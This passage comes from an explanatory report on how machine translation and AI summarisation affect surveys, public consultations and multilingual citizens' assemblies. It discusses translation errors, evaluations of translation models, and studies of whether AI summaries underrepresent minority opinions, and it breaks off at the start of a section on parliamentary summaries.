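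This study also collected no answers to the questions, and its teams did no pretest. The researchers judged the texts for linguistic errors. Counting errors doesn't measure how much each one changes the answers, and one wrong verb may matter more than ten clumsy phrases. The experiment by Tsai and colleagues is therefore more informative about public opinion, and it found a risk that was barely evident from the error counts.

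### Language models as translators and reviewers

Researchers have since used language models for some of the translation that DeepL or Google Translate did in these studies. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation* (Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on translating 26 survey items from English into German. The study tried five prompts at six temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies, and ran each combination five times. The fullest prompt included four worked examples and a list of 477 terms with their established German translations.

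Most of the model's translations closely resembled the versions that human translators and a reviewer had agreed on. The model had trouble with grammatical gender, job titles and instructions to interviewers, and some sentences sounded like translated English. In early trials at temperatures of 0.8 and above, it often dropped sentences or garbled the layout. An online consultation has no interviewers, so errors in their instructions wouldn't matter, but missing sentences would still be a serious problem.

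But resemblance to a reference translation is an indirect test, because two nearly identical German sentences can still draw different answers. A more direct test is to give the model's version to respondents. The team behind the 32 versions did this too. Its data record, *DFG-Project TransBack* (Behr, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), lists a translation by the free version of ChatGPT among the German questionnaires the team fielded.

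The standard of comparison also matters. In *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether ChatGPT-4 could replace human forward and backward translation of a hernia questionnaire into Danish. They used a non-inferiority design, which tests only whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. A model could pass this test and still make the mistakes that back-translation fails to catch.

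Organizers could also use a model to review translations. In *AI-assisted Survey Translation*, Dearstyne, Goerman and colleagues at the US Census Bureau compared human reviewers with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on Spanish translations of 101 survey questions. In one round, the humans reviewed the questions independently and then met to agree on their comments. In another, they followed a formal checklist. The model received a prompt written to match each method.

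| | Team review | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only the humans commented on | 22 | 35 |
| Questions only the model commented on | 12 | 0 |
| Questions both commented on | 21 | 39 |
| Of these, same recommendation | 1 | 0 |
| Of these, partly the same | 8 | 7 |
| Of these, different | 12 | 32 |

Human reviewers commented on more questions than the model did by either method. Even when both commented on the same question, their recommendations almost never matched. The figures don't show who was right, and human reviewers might also disagree with one another. The comments that only the model made were mostly about word choice, grammar and typing errors, which are worth fixing but don't usually make two versions of a question measure different things. The prompt itself gave an example of a problem that can. *¿Tiene usted seguro médico?* is a correct translation of "Do you have health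 insurance?", but people from a country with nationalized healthcare may not understand what it refers to.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, professional linguists marked the errors in 225 DeepL translations of exam questions across nine languages, and several models did the same. GPT-5.2 located on average 44% of the passages that the linguists had marked, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini located 9%. GPT-5.2 was good at recognizing that a translation contained some error, but it marked about half as many passages per text as the linguists did. Each language had only one linguist, so it is unclear how many of the same passages a second one would have marked.

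Models may also be useful before translation begins. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 282 English survey questions and asked for up to five aspects of each that would be hard to translate. Some prompts named Spanish speakers in Spain or Mandarin speakers in mainland China as the audience. The output included useful points about sensitive topics, levels of formality and concepts that don't exist in the other culture. For instance, "peers" can mean different things to different people at work. An organizer who learns this before translation can rewrite the English question, which takes less work than fixing the same problem in 70 translations. The suggestions would still need checking, because some of the difficulties listed may not trouble real respondents.

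### When two answers become one

Some translation errors make two answer options identical, rather than just shifting answers up or down. The Slovenian exam question mentioned earlier asked for two moral judgments, and each answer option gave a pair of them. DeepL translated both "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" as *Ni napačno, ni napačno*, which means "Not wrong, not wrong".

The same error could occur in a public survey about two uses of AI in schools. Suppose that, of 1,000 respondents, 200 think the first use is acceptable and the second is wrong, and 300 think both are acceptable. The mistranslated survey gives the 300 two identical options that fit their opinion and gives the 200 none. Some of the 200 may choose the closest option, and others may skip the question. The analyst can't recover the original 200 and 300 from the counts, however many people take part. The model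 with an intercept and a loading can't recover them either, because the translation has removed an answer that people needed.

This error is easy to catch. A simple program can look for duplicate options, and even back-translation would expose it, since the same English phrase would appear twice. Mohler and colleagues suggest building similar checks into translation templates, for instance to catch reversed scales or missing answer categories.

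A French version of another exam question shows why such checks are not enough. The option "Wrong", meant as a moral judgment, became *Faux*, which means factually incorrect. A respondent who thinks a practice is immoral would have to answer as though judging whether a statement was true. The checks could miss this error because all the options remained distinct and a back-translator might well return "wrong".

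To estimate how much translation errors affected scores, the exam study also gave eight language models the same questions in English and in translation, and compared the results while adjusting for whether a model could solve the English original. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases. An error was associated with a drop of about 6.8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, which averages to roughly 4.3 points over the whole set. These are correlations, so harder passages may explain some of the drop.

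The ranking of the eight models hardly changed, because all of them were tested on the same flawed exams. International surveys lack this protection because people in Slovenia answer the Slovenian version and people in France the French one, so an error in one language affects only that country's place in the ranking. Comparisons between groups who read the same version, such as older and younger Slovenes, are safer if the wording affects both groups alike.

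### Bilingual people and the idea of one true opinion

Comparing countries mixes the effect of language with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Researchers can isolate the effect of language by recruiting bilingual people and randomly assigning each person an interview language. The groups should then hold the same opinions on average before the interview, so a reliable difference in their answers must come from the language version.

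In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies* (2017), the political scientists Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits compared interviews conducted in Estonian and Russian with people in Estonia who spoke both languages. Russian grammar marks the future tense, while Estonian lets speakers use the present tense for future events, so Pérez and Tavits expected the future to feel closer in Estonian. People interviewed in Estonian did express more support for policies with long-term benefits, but the difference disappeared for a policy with no obvious connection to time. In a later experiment with the same two languages, people gave more liberal answers about gender equality in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender.

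Because the interview language was assigned at random, the results are strong evidence that language affected the answers, but weaker evidence that grammar was the reason. Estonian and Russian also carry different political associations in Estonia, so an interview in one may remind people of different news, relatives or arguments than an interview in the other. The question about a policy unconnected with time helps rule out a general tendency to agree more in Estonian, but it can't rule out every other explanation. For example, the difference could come from how the questions about the future happened to be translated.

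Suppose bilingual people asked about AI in schools average 5.0 in English and 4.4 in Portuguese. The Portuguese wording may have lowered the intercept in the simple model by 0.6, in which case opinion is the same in both languages and the translation needs repair. Or thinking in Portuguese may have brought other considerations to mind, such as a child's school rather than the office, and lowered the opinion itself by 0.6. A mixture of the two would produce the same averages, so the averages alone can't distinguish these explanations.

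Several translations into each language would help to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the language itself. If the gap varied greatly between Portuguese versions, wording would be the more likely cause, but if it persisted across many independently written versions, the case for a language effect would be stronger. The 32 German questionnaires show that answers can differ noticeably between two translations into the same language. An experiment with one Estonian and one Russian version therefore can't show how much of its result depends on those two texts.

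This gives some support to the view that no translation is neutral. If the same person would sincerely give different answers in different languages, there may be no single opinion that both versions measure. Adjusting the Portuguese answers upwards to match the English ones would then replace one real answer with another. The shared-language result would also depend on which language everyone shared.

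This conclusion has limits. Pérez and Tavits found differences in average support, but an average can shift modestly while most people keep much the same view in both languages. Many translation problems are also simply mistakes. A Slovenian respondent who wants to call the second of two practices wrong has an opinion that the questionnaire gives her no way to express. *Devem* is less clearly a mistake, but an organizer can still ask a few parents what they think the question means and change the verb if they mention compulsion.

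The gap between bilingual people's answers to two language versions of a question is evidence of how large a difference language can produce when the respondents are otherwise alike. If bilingual respondents differ by 0.6 points between versions, a gap of 0.5 points between Britain and Portugal is weak evidence that the two publics disagree. Analysts cannot correct a country's results by subtracting the bilingual gap, because bilingual people may react differently from the monolingual people who make up most of a national sample.

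## What machine translation does to participants' own words

A survey team can spend weeks translating one question and test the translation before anyone answers it. A consultation that receives 10,000 comments in 30 languages has to translate them within days, or within seconds if participants read one another's comments live. Often nobody checks a translation against the original before other people vote on it.

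A mistranslated comment misrepresents only one person, while a mistranslated question affects everyone who reads it in that language. But errors in comments are harder to find, because the same mistake may never occur twice. These errors may cancel out over many comments, unless the software tends to mistranslate certain kinds of speakers or remarks.

Comments are harder to translate, too. Questionnaire writers avoid slang, jokes and idioms, but people answering in their own words use them freely.

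### What gets lost

Suppose a father in Porto answers the question about AI in schools with *Um chatbot na sala de aula? Era só o que faltava!*, meaning "A chatbot in the classroom? That's all we need!" Translated word for word, his second sentence is "It was the only thing missing", which sounds like enthusiasm. A good current system probably translates this idiom correctly. Humour that depends on a shared culture is harder to translate. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on memes from five films, including the Soviet comedy *Ivan Vasilievich*, and concluded that human analysis remains essential.

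Polite phrasing can mislead readers even when every word is translated correctly. A Japanese participant who writes that a proposal "may be a little difficult" (*sukoshi muzukashii kamo shiremasen*) is often saying no, but an English reader will see a minor reservation.

Translations can also exaggerate. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on translation models by the Chinese company Tencent, cites a headline saying that an athlete had touched 1.4 billion people. Tencent's previous model wrote that these people were "moved to tears". It also mistranslated the athlete's name, Xia Yuyu, as "summer rains".

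Regional varieties cause a different kind of error. *Propinas* means tuition fees in Portugal but bribes in Brazil, so a student in Lisbon who objects to paying for AI out of *propinas* could seem to be alleging corruption. Translation is even worse for varieties that people rarely write. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) compared translation into established African languages with translation into their Mozambican relatives. On spBLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation, a GPT model scored 21.4 for Tsonga but only 7.5 for Xichangana, the related Mozambican variety. Naming the variety in the prompt was not enough to fix this. An organizer who relied on the Tsonga score would greatly overestimate the quality of the translation that Xichangana speakers would read.

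Before software can translate speech, it has to work out what the person said. If it hears "I can't support this" as "I can support this", even a flawless translation of the transcript will reverse the speaker's opinion. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how professional annotators judged translations of news, fiction, social media posts and short video clips. The clips were the hardest to translate, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts.

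Speech matters most for languages that people seldom write. Fongbe is a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. Those recruited for *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) rated their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5 on average and their writing at 2.0. Many people like them would rather talk than type, but the same Fongbe syllable can mean "harvest", "build" or "neck" depending on its tone, so a transcript that gets the tone wrong can contain the wrong word.

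The best-documented loss of a politically loaded word comes from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of EU citizens' assemblies held in 2021 and 2022. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe to Consider a Multilingual...* (2025) describes the case, drawing on a researcher's observation of one assembly. A French-speaking participant proposed something about *égalité* (equality). A Romanian moderator heard the proposal through an interpreter and typed it in Romanian into a shared spreadsheet. When Google Translate put the entry back into French, the word was *émancipation*. Both are plausible political aims, so a reader who had not heard the speaker would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

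The same researcher saw Swedish and Romanian participants misunderstand one another over the "welfare state". The translation may have been correct, but the two groups had lived under very different welfare systems, so better software would not necessarily have helped them.

Some errors are so absurd that they do little harm. *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work* (Pope, 2026) quotes an Estonian interpreter who recalls a machine turning "foot and mouth disease" into "football and infantry". In Missions Publiques' *Multilingualism, a condition for keeping democracy alive*, Colin Scicluna, deputy head of the European Commission's interpretation service, worries more about convincing mistakes, which he says AI is getting better at making. Scicluna has an interest in defending human interpreters, but *émancipation* supports his point.

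### How good machine translation is in late 2026

For widely written languages, the best systems often match professional translators on ordinary text. In the 2025 evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues, the human translations were in the top-ranked group for only six of 15 language pairs, even though the organizers had picked difficult texts where they could. The systems have improved since then.

*Hy-MT3*, from November 2026, has the newest broad comparison. Two language models scored each translation from 0 to 100 against a human reference. The figures below are average scores for translation into and out of English.

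| System | 31 widely used languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B (a small open model) | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| Volcano Translator | 86.2 | 52.1 |

For the strongest models, the gap between common and rarer languages has almost disappeared on this test, so older error rates are a poor guide to how they perform. Adjovi and colleagues had native speakers rate translations from English by three models released in 2024 and 2025. Translations into Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while those into Fongbe scored 1.0 to 2.2. The study covered only 50 sentences and an earlier generation of models, but an organizer who uses a cheap model or a long-established translation service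 may still get a similar gap between languages.

The test sentences are edited prose, which is easier to translate than what people type into a consultation. They have also been public since 2022, so some systems may have seen the reference translations in training. *Hy-MT3* includes a second test that is closer to real use, with 5,000 texts from ten subject areas. Tencent's new model averaged 91.3 on this test, slightly behind GPT-6.1 Sol at 92.5. The judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of the Tencent model's outputs and something omitted or added in 5.5%. Most of the errors must have been small, because only 2.2% of the outputs scored below 60. If the same rates held for 10,000 comments, about 3,200 would contain a mistranslation and 220 would be poor translations. Comments are often shorter than the test texts, which would lower these figures, but they are also less tidy,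 which would raise them.

Scores from model judges also call for caution. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also ranked first in the table. A different automatic method gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 rather than 95 for the common languages, but the two methods were 20 points apart, at 92 and 72, for translation between Mandarin and five other languages used in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. Automatic scoring therefore seems least reliable for the languages where organizers need it most. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with one another, but agreement varies substantially between language pairs and types of text. In the 2025 evaluation, an earlier Hunyuan system, from the same family as *Hy-MT3*, ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language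 pair but did considerably worse with human judges.

Most of the world's 7,000 languages are not in these tests. In *Omnilingual MT*, a project at Meta, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) estimate that their system raises the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to over 400. They also found that models are much better at understanding rare languages than at producing them. In a consultation, organizers may therefore get a usable English version of what a speaker of a small language wrote, while she gets a poor translation of everyone else's comments and may misunderstand what she is voting on.

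### Interpreters, shared languages and software

European assemblies have tried several ways to let people deliberate across languages. The EU's citizens' panels rely on human interpreters and work in all 24 official languages. The panel Pope observed in late 2025 had 150 members, who met over three weekends and split into groups of about a dozen, each with three or four languages. At the Conference on the Future of Europe, groups had 15 people and up to five languages.

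Interpretation slows people down, and observers at both events saw some good in that. A Spanish interpreter told Pope that people can't interrupt one another, so "you force people to listen to someone from beginning to end". The researcher at the Conference reported that strict turn-taking and the interpreters' even voices prevented some of the usual inequalities in who gets to speak, an effect the article calls "equalization in boredom". Doerr had earlier seen slower and more inclusive talk at multilingual European Social Forum meetings.

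But participants at the Conference also complained of listening fatigue, and the interpreters' even tone muffled anger, sadness and irony. Scicluna says a good interpreter conveys the speaker's energy and emotion. That may be the professional ideal, but it isn't what the researcher heard. Interpretation also depended on equipment. When it failed, a 77-year-old Hungarian man could not follow his group, and a facilitator stopped him from chatting directly with a member from another country.

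Members of Luxembourg's Biergerkommitee, a citizens' assembly on the country's future, spoke Luxembourgish, French and German without interpretation. Verhasselt (2026) surveyed and interviewed them for *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly* and found that they thought the discussion was respectful and of high quality. They gave some of the credit to moderation and strict selection, but recognized that using three languages might have limited who could take part. Someone who couldn't follow all three would have struggled to join, so the members' satisfaction is weak evidence of how well the arrangement would suit Luxembourg's other residents.

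*Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) describes an assembly of 40 residents that began in March 2026 in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city. Interpreters translated the presentations given to the whole assembly. In the small groups, a phone on the table ran Dembrane, an AI platform that transcribed the conversation and could translate transcripts and summaries. At the end of each discussion, members and facilitators checked the software's analysis and corrected anything it had misrepresented.

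The organizers had planned to mix languages within the small groups, with facilitators and bilingual members translating for the others. Constant interpretation slowed the conversation and some people hesitated to speak, so after the first session the organizers grouped members by language. Slowness helped in the EU panels, probably because professional interpreters in booths translate while a person is speaking, and the short delay can make people listen. A neighbour at the table usually has to wait until the speaker has finished, which doubles the length of every remark and discourages people from speaking.

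Grouping people by language also changed the software's role. Members now argued mostly with people who shared their language, and ideas reached the other groups partly through translated summaries. One facilitator who didn't speak French followed the French-speaking groups by reading Dembrane's English output. Those groups' members had checked the analysis, but a reader who needs the translation can't tell whether it is accurate. A translation error there would affect a whole table's conclusions, not just one remark.

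Written drafts were a weak point in the EU assemblies too. At the Conference, moderators typed proposals into spreadsheets that Google Translate translated automatically, with the results described above. One facilitator told participants that if a text was good in English, it should be satisfactory. In the panel Pope observed, groups usually edited an English draft while software translated it into four other major languages and interpreters covered the rest. Participants who couldn't read English had to trust a translation of the wording that would count.

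These accounts can't show which arrangement works best, because the assemblies differed in size, budget, subject and membership. The evidence for better listening comes from impressions. Nobody counted interruptions or tested what members remembered. The sources also have their own interests. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry's organization helped design the Esch assembly, which was still running when they wrote, and the interpreters have jobs to protect.

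Asking participants which arrangement they prefer can also mislead. As part of the EUComMeet project, Lohar, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Building neural machine translation systems for multilingual participatory spaces*, built 30 translation models, now outdated, for online deliberation in five European countries. After the project's trial of automatic interpretation, a woman from a rural area said the discussion would have gone more smoothly in English, but then admitted that she could not have followed it.

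### What group experiments have tested

Zhang, Owusu and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups*, tested whether machine translation helps a group reach a better decision. They divided 80 students into 20 teams, each with two native English speakers and two native Mandarin speakers. Each team had to choose the best of four candidates for a research job. Every member received different parts of the candidates' CVs, so a team could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

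Each pair first talked for 15 minutes in its own language, and then all four met for 15 minutes in English. In ten teams, members spent ten minutes before the meeting reading a record of the other pair's conversation. The English speakers read a machine translation of the Mandarin record, and the Mandarin speakers read the English record untranslated. The other ten teams went straight from the pair conversations to the meeting.

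Four of the ten teams that exchanged records chose the best candidate, and none of the other ten did. With only twenty teams, a split this uneven would occur about 9% of the time even if exchanging records made no difference. Zhang and colleagues got a stronger result by scoring each participant on a combination of the team's choice and the participant's own confidence, but the four members of a team share one decision, so their scores are not independent.

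The researchers built the translation system themselves, and its quality was well below that of current systems. English speakers rated the translated records 4.5 out of 7 for clarity, while Mandarin speakers reading original English gave 5.9. The records still seem to have helped, perhaps because they showed each pair what they didn't know. Members who had read them asked one another for more detail during the meeting. This is encouraging for assemblies, where people can ask what somebody meant, but less relevant to online consultations, where a voter sees one translated sentence and can't ask its author to explain.

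Participants were also bad at telling whether they had succeeded. Teams that exchanged records reported an average confidence of 6.2 out of 7. Teams that didn't averaged 5.9, even though all of them had chosen wrongly. An organizer who only asked participants whether the meeting had gone well would have missed these mistakes.

The study can't isolate the effect of translation errors, because it compared teams that had translated records with teams that had none. A third set of teams with accurate human translations would have shown how much difference the errors made.

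Readers may also judge a comment differently just because they believe software translated it. *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation* (Asscher and Glikson, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 284 people evaluated a translation made for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. Everyone saw the same text, but some believed a machine had produced it and others believed a person had. Those who believed it was machine-translated thought it less accurate, less reliable and less likely to help the worker. They also wanted more strongly to change the original message. Professional translators showed the same bias as the other participants.

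The experiment first appeared online in 2021, and attitudes may have changed now that so many people use AI. If the bias persists, it is a problem for consultations that label translated comments. When most participants write in English, for example, the label appears mainly on comments by speakers of other languages. If it reduces votes for those comments even slightly, these people lose support because of their language, however good the translation is. Removing the label would avoid that, but readers would no longer know that an odd phrase might come from the software. Asscher and Glikson measured how people judged a translation, not how they voted on an opinion, so the size of any such effect on votes is unknown.

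### How one mistranslated comment can change a finding

The mother in Porto doesn't want AI in the classroom until her daughter can write a text on her own. If the software softened this to "I'd like my daughter to learn to write on her own as AI comes into the classroom," it would keep her concern about her daughter's writing, but she would appear to accept AI in the classroom before her daughter can write.

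Suppose 1,000 people vote on her comment, of whom 400 oppose AI in class and 600 favour it. If the translation is accurate, 80% of the opponents and 20% of the supporters might vote for it, or 440 people in all. If the translation softens her objection, only half of the opponents might vote for it, because the rest no longer recognize their own position in it, but 90% of the supporters might, for a total of 740. Her comment would then be one of the most popular in the consultation because the translation hides her objection.

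The error then spreads to later steps. Sorting software puts the comment under "teaching writing alongside AI" instead of with the other objections. A classifier that has to choose between support and opposition counts it as mild support. The report says that 74% of participants want schools to keep teaching writing as they adopt AI, and quotes her as an example. All 740 votes are genuine, so the finding looks reliable. Correcting the translation now would not fix the finding, because nobody voted on the corrected sentence.

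The damage from a translation error depends on how the organizers use the comments. If they only count opinions, one misread comment among 10,000 changes the result by 0.01 percentage points. If they draft a statement from a few popular comments, as in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, a single sentence softened in translation can change the statement.

None of these studies shows that current systems soften objections more often than they exaggerate them, and none measured the whole effect of translation errors on a deliberation's outcome. Evaluations such as *Hy-MT3* measure the quality of the text, and Asscher and Glikson measured how readers judge it. Zhang and colleagues measured a group's decision, but without a comparison that would show the effect of errors. According to the article on the Conference on the Future of Europe, by January 2025 no one had systematically analyzed even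 the broader question of how using several languages affects randomly selected assemblies.

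## Whether AI summaries leave out minority opinions

A comment can be translated accurately and still be left out when a model summarizes it along with thousands of others. Both critics and supporters of AI summaries expect rare opinions to be left out most often. The main evidence comes from a test of 18 models on American opinions and a study of European Parliament debates. Both found that models represent some people worse than others, but neither compared the models with people doing the same task.

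### Why a rare view drops out

One cause is a lack of room. If a ten-sentence summary covers comments from 10,000 people, each sentence has to represent 1,000 of them. Suppose 400 participants, like the mother in Porto, want AI kept out of class until children can write. Their proportional share is 0.4 of a sentence, so the summary has to give them either more than their share or nothing. If 15 different views have 4% support each, a model that always leaves out groups of this size will omit the views of 60% of participants.

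Longer summaries are not always more balanced. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 summarize tweets about the allergy drug Claritin and checked whether the summaries represented men's and women's tweets proportionally. One-sentence summaries were the least balanced, but three-sentence summaries were more balanced than five-sentence ones.

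Models also tend to overrepresent common views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites several studies in which the less common perspectives in a model's training data appeared even less often in its output, or not at all. For example, a 70–30 split of opinion might become 90–10. This tendency may be weaker in summarization, because the rare comments are in the model's input.

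The third cause is smoothing, in which a model turns a conflict into balanced wording. "Participants had mixed feelings about AI in schools" is true whether 60 people are in favour and 40 against or the split is 90 to 10. The sentence alludes to both groups, but a reader can't tell how many people objected or why. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) that such failures come from how models combine opinions, not from a lack of information.

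Omissions are hard to catch because they leave nothing in the summary to check. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact, such as a reason, a qualification or a number. Given a random complete summary and a random incomplete one, the best existing checker they tried would identify the incomplete one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method changes the fact in the source text and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It succeeded 76% to 83% of the time, but only about 60% after an adjustment for its sensitivity to wording. Someone also has to specify which fact to look for, so the method can't find an omission that nobody suspects.

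### What DeliberationBank measured

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduces a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, 300 people in the United States wrote answers in their own words, and each person answered only one question. People had to take a side on five of the questions, such as those about tariffs and accepting more refugees. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed their lives or what they thought of tipping.

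Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, rated a summary from 1 to 5, and compared it with a second. They judged how well the summary represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers used 3,600 of these judgments to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, and kept 900 to test it. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, DeliberationJudge predicts how that person would rate the summary on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, while most general-purpose models needed more than eight. Speed mattered because the full test required a score for every opinion paired with every summary.

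In that test, 18 models summarized samples of 10 to 300 opinions, three times each. Average scores across the four criteria ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Eleven of the 18 scored higher on the two-sided questions than on the open ones, probably because answers to the open questions varied more.

Scores rose as the samples grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger collections. But 100 opinions may already contain nearly every common view, so more opinions would add little to a short summary. A view held by 1% of people has a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100 opinions and a 95% chance in a sample of 300. The new views in larger samples are therefore mostly rare ones, which hardly affect an average score.

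### Two kinds of minority

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as a minority. The summaries represented these people less well than they represented everyone else. The gap in the representativeness score was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

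The researchers also defined a minority by how statistically unusual its answers were. They turned each answer into an embedding and identified those that were far from their nearest neighbours. On tariffs, they did this separately for people who expected good effects, expected bad effects or were neutral, and took the most unusual tenth of each group. The summaries represented unusual answers worse too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

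Groups of the same size chosen at random scored only 0.001 to 0.002 below everyone else, so group size does not explain the gaps. When the researchers also repeated the search for unusual answers on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, and each model's average was between 0.031 and 0.040.

The two definitions mostly covered different people, and fewer than 10% of those who met either one met both. One person who identified as part of a minority wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. Another gave a statistically unusual answer about using AI to help brew kombucha but did not feel part of a minority.

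The overlap is close to what chance would produce. The published figures for tariffs imply that about 110 people called themselves a minority, 108 gave unusual answers, and about 18 did both. If the two were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 12. Whether people think they are in a minority is therefore a poor guide to whether their comments are unusual, and an organizer who wants to protect both groups has to look for each separately.

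Neither definition captures the people critics worry about most, those on the less popular side of a dispute. People who feel outnumbered may be wrong. The search for unusual answers about tariffs compared people with others on their own side, so it found unusual reasons for a position rather than unpopular positions. If 30% of participants supported the tariffs for ordinary reasons and a summary ignored them all, this measure might show no gap. The researchers recorded which side each person took, so their data would allow a direct comparison of the two sides.

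### How much the gaps mean

On participants' five-point scale, a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points and a gap of 0.036 about 0.3. Both gaps are modest, but 0.08 is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Feeling outnumbered on tariffs could therefore lower a participant's score about as much as having the worst model write the summary instead of the best.

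A gap is not necessarily a distortion, though. By the standard of input fidelity, a summary should give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio fairness, and distinguish it from equal fairness, which gives every group the same space. To eliminate the gap, a summary would have to represent the kombucha brewer just as well as it represents the many people who use AI at work, and a short summary could do that only by giving kombucha too much space. DeliberationBank has no benchmark for how large a gap proportionality would justify.

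The judge is another source of doubt. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The next-best model in the same comparison reached about 0.20. Each human rating came from one person, so it is unclear how high a correlation any judge could reach. Systematic bias would be more serious than random error. If the judge gives low scores to vague or eccentric opinions regardless of what the summary contains, even a perfect summary would show gaps like these. The random groups can't rule this out because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions. Asking people with minority opinions to rate the summaries would be a better check.

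The judge also works less well on new subjects. On two questions it had not seen in training, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. A consultation on another subject therefore shouldn't rely on it without new human ratings. Because every participant was in the United States, the results cannot show whether people who write in other languages fare worse.

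The paper is also inconsistent about whether the order of comments affects summaries. It lists identifying order bias as a contribution, but its analysis found no meaningful effect. When GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen model summarized 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's position made no consistent difference to its score. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that summaries are sensitive to order.

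In parliamentary debates, by contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found strong order effects. The two results are compatible. Among 1,000 short comments, someone near the beginning or end has probably made the same point as someone in the middle, so a model can neglect the middle and lose little. But a debate summary that skips a speaker loses that speaker's contribution, even if a colleague said something similar.

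### What newer models do with rare arguments

All the models in DeliberationBank date from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable test of minority opinions seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which had four models sort, but not summarize, 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were from 2026.

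All four models were good at telling support from opposition, with average accuracies between 93% and 96%. They differed much more in how they described people's arguments. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.4 used 196 to 288 different themes and Mistral Medium 122 to 145. The two newer models also spread the comments more evenly, equivalent to using about 64 themes of equal size, compared with about 36 for Mistral Medium. More themes give a rare argument a better chance of getting its own theme, but whoever writes the summary may still leave out the smallest ones.

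The models rarely agreed on the main argument of a comment. All four gave equivalent themes for only 1.4% of comments, and 78% of comments received three or four different themes. One convenience store worker complained that a fixed stock requirement would waste perishable food. Gemini labelled this "inventory waste", while Llama and Mistral labelled it "small business impact". Both labels are defensible, but a policymaker who read only the themes would learn about the waste from Gemini's label and not from Llama's or Mistral's.

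Najera and colleagues also gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed. All four models now chose the same category for 30% of comments. But the comments became concentrated in a few categories, equivalent to about five of equal size, so much of the detail was lost. The models' accuracy in choosing a category ranged from 41% to 70% on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. If a consultation reports only how accurately its model identified support and opposition, which is typically above 90%, readers therefore learn little about whether rare arguments were preserved.

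### Omission and misattribution in parliamentary summaries

A summary can misrepresent people by leaving them out or by attributing to them things they did not say. Cunningham and colleagues measured these two errors separately. They used European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped publishing translated transcripts. The debates had 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries, using four methods on both the multilingual and the English transcripts.

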